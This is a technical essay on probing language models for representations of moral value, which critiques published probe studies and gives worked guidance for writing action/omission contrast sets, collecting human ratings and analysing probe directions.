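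The paper prints ten of the 96 sentences. A good one describes somebody smuggling clean water into a war-torn city on foot, at the risk of being shot. In the bad ones, people set off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami, engineer a virus that targets an ethnic group and fake a world leader's declaration of war. All ten describe actions. (This count and those below are not from the paper, which doesn't classify its sentences as actions or omissions.)

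If the other 86 sentences are similar, action is equally common on both sides and cancels out of the difference of means. This balance is better than the uneven mix in the worked example, but it leaves the direction untested on omissions. The model's directions for action and moral value might also overlap, and balanced texts don't remove that overlap. Other cues are uneven, since the printed bad deeds are mostly technological attacks on whole populations. A classifier based on words about weapons and nations might therefore do well.

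Cho and colleagues print all of their core test items, which are seven good deeds, three neutral ones and seven bad ones. For each of four annotations, the table shows how often it occurs among the 14 good and bad deeds and the accuracy of the best rule that uses only that annotation.

| Annotation | Good deeds | Bad deeds | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes an action | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Has "I" as an agentive subject | 7 | 7 | 50% |
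| States the result the person is aiming at | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| States a cost or risk to the person | 5 | 0 | 86% |

Two of the action labels are debatable. Forgiving a brother's killer changes little in the outside world, and abandoning children at a rest stop combines the act of leaving with a continuing failure to care for them. Counting either as an omission would barely affect the first row.

Surprisingly, a rule based only on sacrifice (last row) gets 12 of the 14 sentences right. The good people give up a kidney, spend their retirement savings or defy threats, while none of the bad people is said to risk anything. The rule comes from reading those same 14 sentences, so it could well be less accurate on new ones. Sacrifice is a legitimate part of how praiseworthy a person is but irrelevant to how good the outcome is, so whether it counts as a cue depends on which of these the probe is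 meant to measure.

Reading the texts can also catch clerical errors. The appendix table for the grammar contrast lists the ungrammatical sentences under "positive", the reverse of the main text. Copying that table into code would reverse the grammar direction.

### Validation and results

To validate the moral direction, Cho and colleagues projected 464 moral scenarios onto it and compared the positions with people's ratings from five earlier studies. The correlations were statistically significant, but with 464 scenarios, any correlation above about 0.09 is significant. In the worked example's mix of texts, a detector that responded only to action would correlate at 0.61 with the moral label, well above that threshold.

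New scenarios also do little to rule out a cue that they share with the old ones. In the example the paper quotes, somebody pushes an amputee in front of a train, which is an intentional action with physical contact. Anyone repeating this validation should report the correlation separately for actions and omissions.

The researchers also projected items that people had rated for unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather, onto the moral direction. None of these ratings correlated significantly with the items' positions on it. This rules out a direction that responds to any kind of magnitude, but a detector of human agency would probably also pass this test, since none of the items describes conduct.

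The main experiment crossed moral value with grammatical and economic value. For grammar, the researchers wrote each of the 17 core sentences with four levels of grammatical error. For economic value, they added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Each set therefore has 68 sentences but only 17 different deeds. People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

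Many models' ratings were not. The table shows how strongly each model's grammar and price ratings followed moral ratings, and how well its price ratings followed actual prices (on a logarithmic scale).

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
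| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about funding clean water that, as printed, is missing a plural. Moral content influenced grammar and price ratings, but moral ratings hardly changed with grammar or price. The influence also depended on the prompt. The correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's moral and grammar ratings fell from 0.48 to 0.16 when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, but rose to 0.72 when they added a few rated examples.

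The activations showed a similar overlap. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammar directions correlated at 0.75. For the moral and economic directions, the correlation was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. Because the sign flipped within eight layers, checking a moral direction against an action direction at only one layer could mislead, since the two could appear aligned, opposed or unrelated depending on the layer.

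### What reversing the moral direction did

Cho and colleagues then altered the activations while the models answered. For an activation x and a moral direction d of length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − α(d·x)d

With α = 1, this removes the activation's component along d, and with α = 2 it reverses that component, so a sentence two units towards "good" ends up two units towards "bad". Removal had no reliable effect on moral ratings, and the researchers could not explain why. They therefore used reversal, applying it at every token position of one layer at a time.

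In Qwen2.5-7B, reversal in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, but ratings of animal size, temperature and wetness did not change.

This is good evidence that something along the direction affects moral ratings and interferes with the other two. But the moral ratings can't depend on that direction alone. If they did, reversing it should have reversed their order, and a correlation of 0.68 means most of the order survived.

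The result also doesn't show what the "something" is. If part of the direction represents agency or harm caused, reversal flips that too. The unrelated attributes can't show whether this happens, but asking who acted in the same sentences, whether they meant to and whether they caused the outcome could. If reversal also changed those answers, the direction would represent more than moral value.

### Separating moral value from pleasantness

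Good deeds are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant, so affective valence is an obvious rival explanation. Cho and colleagues wrote 17 morally neutral scenarios, ranging from the first warm day after winter to a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They gave these scenarios the same grammatical errors and priced objects as before.

For grammar, valence had less effect than morality in all 11 models that had shown the problem, with average correlations of 0.18 for valence and 0.37 for morality. The results for price were less clear. Valence correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5-7B it correlated more strongly (0.85) than morality did (0.73). In that model, unpleasantness lowered the estimated price even without any wrongdoing.

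A second control paired good deeds with unpleasant circumstances and bad deeds with pleasant ones to partly separate morality from valence. In ratings by Claude Opus 4.8, this lowered the correlation between the two from 1.00 to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the price set. After adjustment for the remaining valence, Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings still correlated with its grammar ratings (0.30) and price ratings (0.46).

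Both controls test the models' ratings, not the moral direction. A team that wants to use the direction as a probe would still have to project the warm day and the dead rat onto it and check whether the two projections are far apart.

The second control also introduces an action cue. In one of its sentence pairs, a ward manager blames the night nurse for a wrong dose. The good narrator admits that he gave it, and the bad narrator says nothing. In another pair, an old man overpays a stallholder by twenty. The good stallholder runs after him with the money, while the bad one puts it in the till. The better conduct is more active in both pairs, whereas the bad texts usually contain more action. The researchers introduced this reversed imbalance while removing a different cue, which is a good reason to repeat the annotation whenever anyone rewrites the texts.

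Only one of the paper's checks comes close to testing for action and agency cues. The researchers used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a single list of numbers, to compare a moral direction with one for how physical a movement is. The correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.58 between the moral and grammatical directions. They built these directions from lists of descriptive words rather than from sentences about conduct. The result suggests that, at least in that model, the representation of the word "ethical" has little to do with physical movement, but the check did not cover omissions or the moral direction in the models they probed.

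The paper's other checks make it unlikely that rare wording or famous brand names explain the overlap between kinds of value, but they do not show whether action, intention, causation or sacrifice contributes to the moral direction.

### Moral sentences and their neutral twins

A different design pairs each moral sentence with a similar neutral one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, introduced 240 such pairs, 40 for each of six categories of moral concern, such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. One pair is "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman".

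Both sentences in that pair describe an action, in the active voice, by the same subject towards the same person, so none of these features can help a classifier tell them apart. But betrayal, unlike a greeting, harms the woman, implies that the subject knew what she was doing and is unpleasant to read about. The twins control for the grammar of agency but not for causation, intention or valence.

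Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from handwritten examples. Automatic filters compared length and overall similarity, searched for keywords, and removed duplicates. A language model also judged whether the neutral sentences really were neutral. None of these filters checked whether the two sentences in a pair matched in action or intention.

The label also differs from the one most moral probes use, because it separates moral content from neutral content rather than good from bad. A direction fitted to it should respond to moral relevance, so a high score wouldn't show whether the conduct was good or bad.

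Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each category in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Every probe classified at least 15 of its 16 held-out sentences correctly at the first layer, before the model had done much to combine words into meanings. Vocabulary alone may therefore be enough to tell the twins apart, which a word-counting baseline could easily test.

The paper mainly examines how the six directions relate. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26 in the middle layers, so they partly overlap. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013. These probes worked perfectly at their best layers, so the low similarity is not due to a failure to learn.

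A further comparison shows how much the choice of neutral texts matters. When the six non-moral probes shared a single pool of 40 neutral statements, the average similarity between their directions jumped to 0.53. A short calculation explains why. Let each direction be the average activation m of its marked texts minus the average activation n of the neutral texts:

d₁ = m₁ − n and d₂ = m₂ − n

Suppose that m₁, m₂ and n are perpendicular and all have length L. Then d₁·d₂ = L², which comes entirely from the shared n, and each direction has a squared length of 2L². Their cosine similarity is L²/(2L²) = 0.5, even though the two concepts have nothing in common. Pairing each moral sentence with its own neutral counterpart avoids this, so the 0.26 is not simply a result of comparing loaded texts with bland ones.

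However, the comparison with 0.013 is limited evidence, because the six moral categories are related, while tense, topic and sentiment are largely unrelated, and any family of related concepts might share a direction. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part could be general emotional charge and names the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral texts, each paired with a neutral version. One such set could cover six kinds of misfortune, such as illness, storms and lost luggage. A similar control for agency would use six kinds of harmless, deliberate action, each paired with a text in which the same event happens by accident. If either family also reached 0.26, the moral directions would no longer look unusual.

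Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the six directions from 30 published vignettes written and validated by other researchers. In OLMo-2 7B, the old and new directions for the same category had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different categories within the original texts averaged 0.41 when computed by the same method, although at a different layer. If those averages are typical, the loyalty direction resembled the fairness direction from the same texts more than it resembled the loyalty direction from other texts. Using only five vignettes per category lowers the first figures, and a shared neutral baseline raises the second. Even so, much of each direction seems to reflect how a particular set of sentences was written.

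On longer stories about moral dilemmas, the probe directions still ranked the moral text above its paired neutral text in over 95% of pairs for every category. But the original thresholds often failed because the scores as a whole had shifted, and the authority and loyalty probes classified the stories at close to chance. When checking a probe on new texts, it therefore helps to report both the ranking of pairs and the accuracy at the original threshold, since low accuracy with a good ranking means that the threshold needs to change rather than the direction.

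Reblitz-Richardson also removed and added the directions while the 7B model generated text, and its continuations changed. Reblitz-Richardson treats this result as preliminary because there was no comparison with random directions, and because the largest changes came from pushing the activations well outside their normal range.

### When the label is an answer letter

The probes of Xu and colleagues show that reading the prompt matters as much as reading the scenario. In each of six models, they fitted a separate probe to each part of ETHICS, a benchmark with five parts named after approaches to morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% on the virtue part and 84% on the utilitarianism part.

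The labels mean different things in different parts. For commonsense morality, the label is a moral verdict on whether conduct is acceptable. For virtue, it marks whether a behaviour reflects a given trait, so a spiteful act paired with "spiteful" is labelled yes, just as a generous act paired with "generous" is. A probe could score 95% on the virtue questions by matching descriptions to traits, without distinguishing good traits from bad ones.

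The utilitarian prompts show two scenarios, marked A and B, and ask which is preferable. Xu and colleagues randomly put the pleasant scenario first or second, so a probe can't succeed by always predicting the same position. But the label is 1 when the pleasant scenario is A and 0 when it is B, so it also encodes the letter of the correct answer. The probes read the activation at the last token, just before the model would print that letter. A direction could therefore predict the label perfectly by representing only whether the answer is A, without representing welfare.

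That would explain why steering models along the probes' directions changed their preference for answering A or B but did not make their answers more accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes seem to capture the structure of the task rather than its ethical content. Their paraphrase test also supports this conclusion, because a probe for ethical content should have scored reworded scenarios about the same as the originals, and these probes did not.

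A simple remedy is to present every item in both orders and fit the probe to a property of the scenario, such as whether it is the pleasant one, rather than to the answer. Swapping the order then reverses the score along a direction that tracks the answer letter, but not along one that tracks the scenario's value.

Xu and colleagues still regard several findings as solid, including the uneven transfer of probes between the five parts. In Llama-3.3-70B, a deontology probe was right on 67% of virtue questions, while a commonsense probe was right on 51% of justice questions, which is about chance. They argue that transfer would have been uniform if the model had a single dimension from bad to good. But such a model could also produce uneven transfer if "yes" meant "acceptable" in one part and "this trait fits" in another. Testing their argument would require asking the same question about all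 the scenarios.

The probes' confidence stayed high even where transfer was near chance, so it did not reveal these failures. The researchers also found that models answered less consistently when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.36 in three models. The researchers did not control for question difficulty, and hard questions could easily produce both the disagreement and the inconsistency.

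### The missing comparison

A search of the literature up to late 2026 found no published probe fitted or tested on texts that cross moral value with action and omission. Such a design needs four kinds of text, and the pair about the night nurse contains two of them, a good action (speaking up) and a bad omission (staying silent). It lacks a bad action, such as falsely accusing the nurse, and a good omission, such as keeping quiet about something she had said in confidence.

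## Writing scenarios that cross moral value with action and omission

A crossed design needs all four kinds of text for each situation. Here is a first attempt, set in a hospital where an alarm sounds if a patient stops breathing.

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The nurse switched the alarm off, and the patient died. | The nurse switched the alarm on, and the patient lived. |
| Omission | The nurse left the alarm off, and the patient died. | The nurse left the alarm on, and the patient lived. |

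Half of the texts in each column describe actions, so "switched" and "left" don't help a classifier predict the label. But "off" appears in both bad texts and neither good one, so a probe could score 100% by detecting that word alone.

### A twin that reverses the cue

The remedy is to pair the situation with a second one in which "off" is the good position. For example, a heater in a block of flats might leak gas whenever its valve is on.

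| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The caretaker switched the valve on, and the tenant died. | The caretaker switched the valve off, and the tenant lived. |
| Omission | The caretaker left the valve on, and the tenant died. | The caretaker left the valve off, and the tenant lived. |

Across the eight texts, "off" now appears in two bad texts and two good ones.

Someone who switches an alarm off usually knows they did so, but someone who leaves it off may not have noticed that it was off. The omission sentence can make this knowledge explicit: "The nurse saw that the alarm was off and left it off." The action sentence then needs a matching clause: "The nurse saw that the alarm was on and switched it off."

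That clause adds another cue, the word for the starting position. The alarm is initially on in the bad action and the good omission, and off in the other two versions. If only the nurse scenario were used, a probe that responded to the starting position would seem to show an interaction between moral value and action. In the twin scenario, the valve is initially off in the bad action and the good omission, so using both scenarios cancels this cue too.

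"Died" and "lived" still predict the label perfectly. One solution is to cut the endings and open every version with a sentence explaining what the device does. No single word then predicts the label, and a logistic regression on word counts would learn nothing from the eight texts. A reader has to combine the device with its final position to tell good from bad. This works for a probe of wrongness or blame, but a probe of outcomes needs texts that state outcomes. In some of those, death can be the good result, as in "The nurse switched the steriliser on, and the bacteria died."

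### Separating the outcome from the agent

In the nurse and valve texts, the people who behave badly always get bad results, so the outcome and blame labels agree in every case. These texts can't show whether a probe detects outcome or blame. Adding cases where the labels differ can distinguish the two.

| Text | Outcome | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A storm cut the power to the alarm, and the patient died. | Bad | None |
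| The nurse switched the alarm off because the chart listed the bed as empty, and the patient died. | Bad | Little or no blame |
| The nurse switched the alarm off, hoping the patient would die, but a doctor looked in and the patient lived. | Good | Heavy blame |
| The nurse left the alarm off, hoping the patient would die, but a doctor looked in and the patient lived. | Good | Heavy blame |
| The nurse switched the alarm on only because its dark screen looked untidy, and the patient lived. | Good | Little or no praise |

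A probe that only detects death would get every outcome in this table right but would be wrong about blame in the first four rows. A storm can't do wrong, so if a wrongness probe scores the storm as high as the nurse who deliberately switched the alarm off, the probe is responding to harm.

### Omissions without "not"

Writers often describe an omission by saying what somebody did not do. If they do this in a contrast set, a probe for omission may detect negation instead. Any imbalance in negation between good and bad texts also becomes a cue to moral value.

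Negation can cause truth probes to fail. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that sorts plain statements correctly but negated ones backwards with a direction that sorts both correctly. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the second for about 10%. A moral probe from an early layer could likewise sort "The nurse did not help" backwards.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) crosses negation with truth by giving each fact four forms: true and false, each with and without a negation. The same can be done for action and omission:

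| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The nurse gave the drug. | The nurse did not withhold the drug. |
| Omission | The nurse withheld the drug. | The nurse did not give the drug. |

Moral value then depends on the opening sentence. Giving the drug is good if the patient has an infection that it cures and bad if the patient is dangerously allergic to it.

"Did not withhold" sounds slightly odd because it suggests that somebody expected the nurse to withhold the drug. Some of the negated actions should therefore attach the "not" to an incidental detail, as in "The nurse gave the drug and did not wait for the porter."

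Omission verbs also need care, because "neglected" and "abandoned" imply that the omission was bad, while "spared" implies that it was good. "Left", "kept" and "withheld" are more neutral, although "withheld" still sounds a little worse than "gave". Each verb should appear equally often in good and bad texts.

Even the sentence before a negation can help predict it. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), a simple classifier was right 57.7% of the time when predicting from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation, against 50% for guessing. A writer can remove this weak signal by using the same opening for the action and omission versions of a scenario.

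Finally, researchers can test the wording directly. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of statements with opposite polarity to check whether a probe stays consistent. A moral probe should give "withheld the drug" and "did not give the drug" nearly the same score. Repeating the test in every model is worthwhile because *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that generalization across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

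### Good omissions that deserve praise

People will probably rate a nurse's leaving an alarm on as barely better than neutral because it is unremarkable, while switching the alarm on just in time looks like a rescue.

Suppose people rate the bad action −8, the bad omission −6, the good action 6 and the good omission 1 on a scale from −10 to 10. A probe that matched these ratings exactly would separate good from bad by 14 points among actions but only 7 among omissions. The probe would appear to work half as well on omissions, but the gap would be smaller mainly because the good omission was only weakly good.

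Omissions look better when the person resists temptation or pressure. Someone might refuse a bribe, pass up a chance for revenge or keep a friend's secret under questioning. The refusal should be silent where possible, because saying "no" is itself an action. Here is a bribery item in which a builder wants a safety inspector to pass a dangerous bridge:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Bad action | The builder's money lay on the desk. The inspector took it. |
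| Good omission | The builder's money lay on the desk. The inspector left it there. |
| Good action | The builder's money was already in the inspector's account. The inspector sent it back. |
| Bad omission | The builder's money was already in the inspector's account. The inspector left it there. |

The good omission and the bad omission end with the same sentence, so only the opening distinguishes them. The inspector faces the same temptation in all four versions and gives up the same amount in both good ones. Keeping the sacrifice equal matters because sacrifice was a strong cue in the test sentences of *Value Entanglement*.

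Adding "deliberately" to strengthen a weak omission could make the bad texts worse without making the good texts better, because information about control can affect blame and praise differently. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, people blamed agents less for bad actions done on impulse, but did not praise them less for good actions done on impulse. The safest course is to put the word in all four versions or in none.

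Remarks about character should get the same treatment. Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, found that both blame and praise were sensitive to inferences about the agent's character. Describing only the inspector who refuses the money as "honest" would add a cue unrelated to omission.

### Subjects, bystanders and bosses

In all the examples so far, the responsible person is the grammatical subject. A probe might respond to the subject alone, especially since activations tend to follow grammar more closely than who did what to whom.

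Passive sentences such as "The alarm was left off by the nurse" help separate the responsible person from the grammatical subject. So do sentences with another person as the subject, such as "The patient slept under an alarm that the nurse had switched off." Swapping roles gives a further check. In "The doctor switched off the alarm that the nurse had set", the doctor is responsible. Exchanging "doctor" and "nurse" makes the nurse responsible, though the sentence still uses the same words.

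Denning and colleagues point out that if all the sentences are active or passive, a classifier could work out whether two of them have the same roles by combining the order of the nouns with the presence of "by". They therefore added forms such as "It was the man who gave the woman the milk." They also chose events in which either person could plausibly be the agent. A sentence about a nurse treating a patient would be unsuitable, because a classifier could guess from the nouns alone who treated whom.

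Lee and colleagues, whose mirror frames reverse what happens by default, built their dilemmas by several rules that also suit descriptions of completed conduct:

- If another person is about to do something in the omission version, the same person must be present but waiting in the action version. Otherwise, the number of people becomes a cue.
- That person must not be the agent's superior. Someone who fails to stop a boss may be obeying, and obedience is a separate influence on moral judgment.
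- If neither option is clearly inaction, the situation should be dropped. This removed 19 of their 680 starting dilemmas.

One of their solutions suits a probe less well. The agent has scheduled a bank transfer earlier, and the omission consists of letting it go through, but scheduling the transfer was itself an action. The bribery item avoids this problem because the builder pays the money in.

### Who should rate the texts

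Writers should check their labels against other people's judgments. Separate groups should rate moral value, agency and causation, because badness can raise ratings of the other two. For example, someone who has just condemned the nurse may misjudge how much control she had.

Using separate groups of raters doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people rating agency can still see that the patient died. For those ratings, the writer can add a harmless counterpart to each situation, such as a nurse who switches off a radio in an empty room.

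The value group needs a question that matches what the probe is meant to detect. Nobody should see two versions of the same situation, since comparing them would reveal the study's purpose. Denning and colleagues took this precaution when they collected similarity ratings, and also mixed in unrelated sentence pairs to hide the purpose. They rescaled each person's ratings to the same average and spread, so people who used only part of the scale counted equally.

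Ratings can show that a good omission is too weak or that a supposed omission looks like an action. They shouldn't be used automatically to make actions and omissions equally bad. If raters judge omissions more leniently, matching the ratings means giving omissions worse consequences, which introduces a difference in harm.

### What a yes or no measures

Many studies follow the scenario with a question such as "Is this wrong? Answer yes or no" and read the activation just before the model answers. Factors other than the model's moral evaluation also affect the answer.

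Huang measured these other influences in ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models ran in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning and answered questions about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action harms somebody or breaks a moral rule for the greater good.

The basic comparison asks whether the model approves of that course and, separately, whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

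stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model endorses the course 20% of the time when endorsing it means answering "yes" and 70% of the time when it means answering "no". Its stance is −0.1, close to neutral, but its pull is −0.5 because it mostly answers "no" to both questions.

That pull could come from the word "no" or from its position, because "no" is the second option in "yes or no". Huang therefore also printed the options as "no or yes". If d₁ is the pull with "yes" first and d₂ the pull with "no" first, then

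word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2

A preference for the second option changes sign when the order is reversed, while a preference for the word does not.

Answering "yes" also combines choosing a word with affirming what the question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, such as A for yes and B for no, and independently varied the letters' meanings, their order and whether the question asked about approving or opposing. Any remaining preference for affirming the question, whichever letter expresses it, is a bias towards the affirmative verdict. In the table, positive numbers indicate a bias towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict, and effects can range from -1 to 1.

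| Model, with reasoning off | Pull with "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 has a strong bias toward the word "no", but hardly any toward rejecting what the question proposes. Luna looks almost unbiased in the ordinary test but has the largest bias toward the affirmative verdict of any configuration, possibly because a bias against the word "yes" cancels it out in ordinary yes/no questions.

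Luna's effect also appeared when numerals or plus and minus signs replaced the letters, but it depended on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite course, instead of only changing "approve" to "oppose", the effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and none of the three estimates was clearly different from zero. A word effect of −0.29 appeared instead. The +0.42 effect is therefore specific to one kind of question rather than a fixed trait of Luna.

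Reasoning reduced some effects but not all. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70, and high effort lowered Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict to +0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect, but the word effect remained.

The effects are strongest when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance as measured by its graded ratings, m is the strength of the pull, s is how gradually the answers shift from one side to the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With m and s both at 0.2, a neutral model (θ = 0) endorses the course 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other. At θ = 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The pull's effect would therefore be much easier to detect with contested omissions than with a contrast set of obvious crimes.

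### Reading the activation somewhere else

Huang studied answers rather than activations, but the probes of Xu and colleagues may have detected the letter a model was about to print. Yes/no questions carry the same risk. If a model correctly answers "Is this wrong?", its answer is "yes" for every bad text and "no" for every good one, so a probe could detect the upcoming answer instead of the text's moral value.

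Two studies of activations make this a serious possibility. Laubrock trained probes to distinguish human from AI writing and tested how well they transferred between pretrained and finetuned versions of the same models. Probes applied to activations from the text itself lost at most 0.15 on average in d′, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. Probes applied at the last position before the answer lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. What a probe finds at that position depends more on how the model has learned to answer.

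Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether probes trained to detect correct answers instead detect answers that are likely under the model. They placed candidate answers after each question and read the activation at the answer's last token. They trained one set of probes on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer and another on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one, labeling the correct answer as positive in both. They compared the probes with a baseline that picked the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On new questions, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first set beat the baseline and the second did worse than it.

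They also trained probes only on wrong answers, to predict which of two the model assigned a higher probability. On science questions, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. It had learned to detect which answer the model rated more likely, which is usually the correct one. A moral probe could likewise detect the model's probabilities instead of moral value, because a model usually rates the conventional moral answer as more likely.

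Confidence is another cue. In the same study, probes at the last prompt token predicted with 63% to 78% accuracy which of two questions the model would answer more consistently. If the bad actions in a contrast set are blatant and the good omissions are debatable, a probe could distinguish them by the model's confidence.

There are several ways to avoid reading the answer:

- Ask no question. End every text with the same neutral sentence, such as "The shift ended at seven", and read the activation at its full stop.
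- If the model's answer is needed too, put the question after the scenario but read the activation at the end of the scenario. In models that read from left to right, the later question can't affect it.
- Collect the model's own moral judgments as graded ratings or free text. Huang asked models to say in their own words what they would do, and two other models then classified the responses. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings.
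- If the probe has to read the position before an answer, ask both "Was this wrong?" and "Was this acceptable?" about every text.

The last option also shows what the probe detects. Suppose bad texts score 5 points higher than good ones when the question is "Was this wrong?", but 3 points lower when it is "Was this acceptable?". The average of 5 and −3 is 1, which is the part of the gap that depends on the scenario. Half the difference between them is 4, which is the part that depends on the answer. A researcher who used only the first question would have attributed all 5 points to moral value.

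Without the question, nothing prompts the model to judge the nurse, so it may represent the wrongness of her conduct only weakly. A low score at a neutral full stop therefore doesn't prove that the model can't make the distinction.

### Checks on the finished set

Before fitting a probe, the team can run these checks on the text file:

- All versions of a situation share an item number. Laubrock kept each original text and everything derived from it in one group, so that no probe was tested on a topic it had seen in training.
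- A word-counting classifier scores close to 50% on situations left out of its training.
- Text length, "not" and passive sentences are equally common in all four combinations of value and action.
- Someone who did not write the texts can sort them into actions and omissions without seeing the labels.
- Raters put both good versions on the good side of neutral.
- The storms, mistakes and failed attempts have a separate label for each target.

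### How many situations

The number of situations matters more than the number of texts. Huang's 1.35 million trials gave very precise results for each dilemma, but the main analysis covered only 18 dilemmas, so the margins of error are based on 18 cases. Likewise, ten more paraphrases of the nurse item would provide little evidence about scenarios with inspectors or caretakers.

Suppose a team wants to know whether actions score higher than omissions after moral value has been balanced. Let δ be the average difference divided by its standard deviation across situations. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of situations needed is about

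n = (2.8/δ)²

If δ is 0.2, a small effect, this gives 196 situations. With only 20 situations, δ would have to be about 0.63.

About 200 situations also give a reasonable estimate of accuracy. If a probe is right on 75% of omissions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points when the probe tends to get both omissions in a situation right or both wrong, and about 4 points when its errors on the two are independent. Testing the probe on all 200 situations requires fitting it several times, each time holding out a different group for testing.

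A sensible target is therefore 100 pairs of twins, which makes 200 situations and 800 texts. With ten ratings per text, a good omission whose true average is one standard deviation above neutral would get an average rating below neutral less than once in a thousand times. That requires 8,000 ratings per question. If each person rates 40 texts, the team needs 200 people each for moral value, agency and causation.

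## Training the probe and measuring what it responds to

The analysis can start with averages, before anybody trains a classifier. At each layer, the team averages the activations separately for bad actions, bad omissions, good actions and good omissions. It then subtracts good from bad twice, once among the actions and once among the omissions:

D_act = mean(bad actions) − mean(good actions)

D_om = mean(bad omissions) − mean(good omissions)

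Half the sum of these two differences is the general moral direction G, and half the gap between them is the interaction I:

G = (D_act + D_om)/2

I = (D_act − D_om)/2

Whatever an action adds to good and bad texts alike cancels out within D_act, so neither G nor I contains it.

As before, let u be a unit vector representing moral value. Suppose bad actions carry −2u, bad omissions carry −u, and good texts of both kinds carry +u. Then D_act = −3u and D_om = −2u, so G = −2.5u and I = −0.5u. The interaction points in the same direction as G. This model represents badness on one scale, with harmful actions further along it than harmful omissions.

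### Extra weight or a stray cue

In that example, actions score half a point higher than omissions on average, which might suggest that the probe responds to an action cue. The four separate averages show whether it does. The table gives scores along a badness direction for three imaginary models.

| Pattern | Bad action | Bad omission | Good action | Good omission | Average effect of action | Interaction |
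|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action weighs more | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every action scores higher | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action makes bad worse and good better | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A stray cue produces the pattern in the middle row, where acting raises a rescuer's badness score as much as a killer's. This happens when the model's directions for action and badness overlap, and balanced texts don't prevent it. The top row resembles people's ratings of Sam the mechanic. They rated his bad choice as worse when he made it by switching the train, but didn't reliably rate his good choice as better. In the bottom row, the average effect of action is zero, so a team that only compared actions with omissions would find no effect.

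The top row shows an error if the probe is meant to track outcomes, but a wrongness probe perhaps should behave this way. A factor may matter in one case and not in another (Kagan's point about the additive fallacy), and the average can hide this variation, so the team should also look at the interaction in each situation.

### When harm by action has its own direction

Now suppose that bad actions carry −u + 3w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to u, and the other texts stay as they were. D_act becomes −2u + 3w, while D_om is still −2u. The interaction is 1.5w, which is perpendicular to u. In this case, the model represents harm by action with an extra component, not just as more of the same badness. That component might represent intention or physical force.

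G is now −2u + 1.5w, so the "general" direction from a perfectly balanced set still includes w, which only harmful actions have. The problem shows up in the cosine similarity between D_act and D_om, which is 1 in the first example and 0.55 in this one.

Noise can lower that cosine too. Suppose each situation's interaction varies randomly around the average by 0.1 in each of an activation's 4,096 numbers. After averaging over 200 situations, the leftover noise has a length of about

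√(4096 × 0.1²/200) = 0.45

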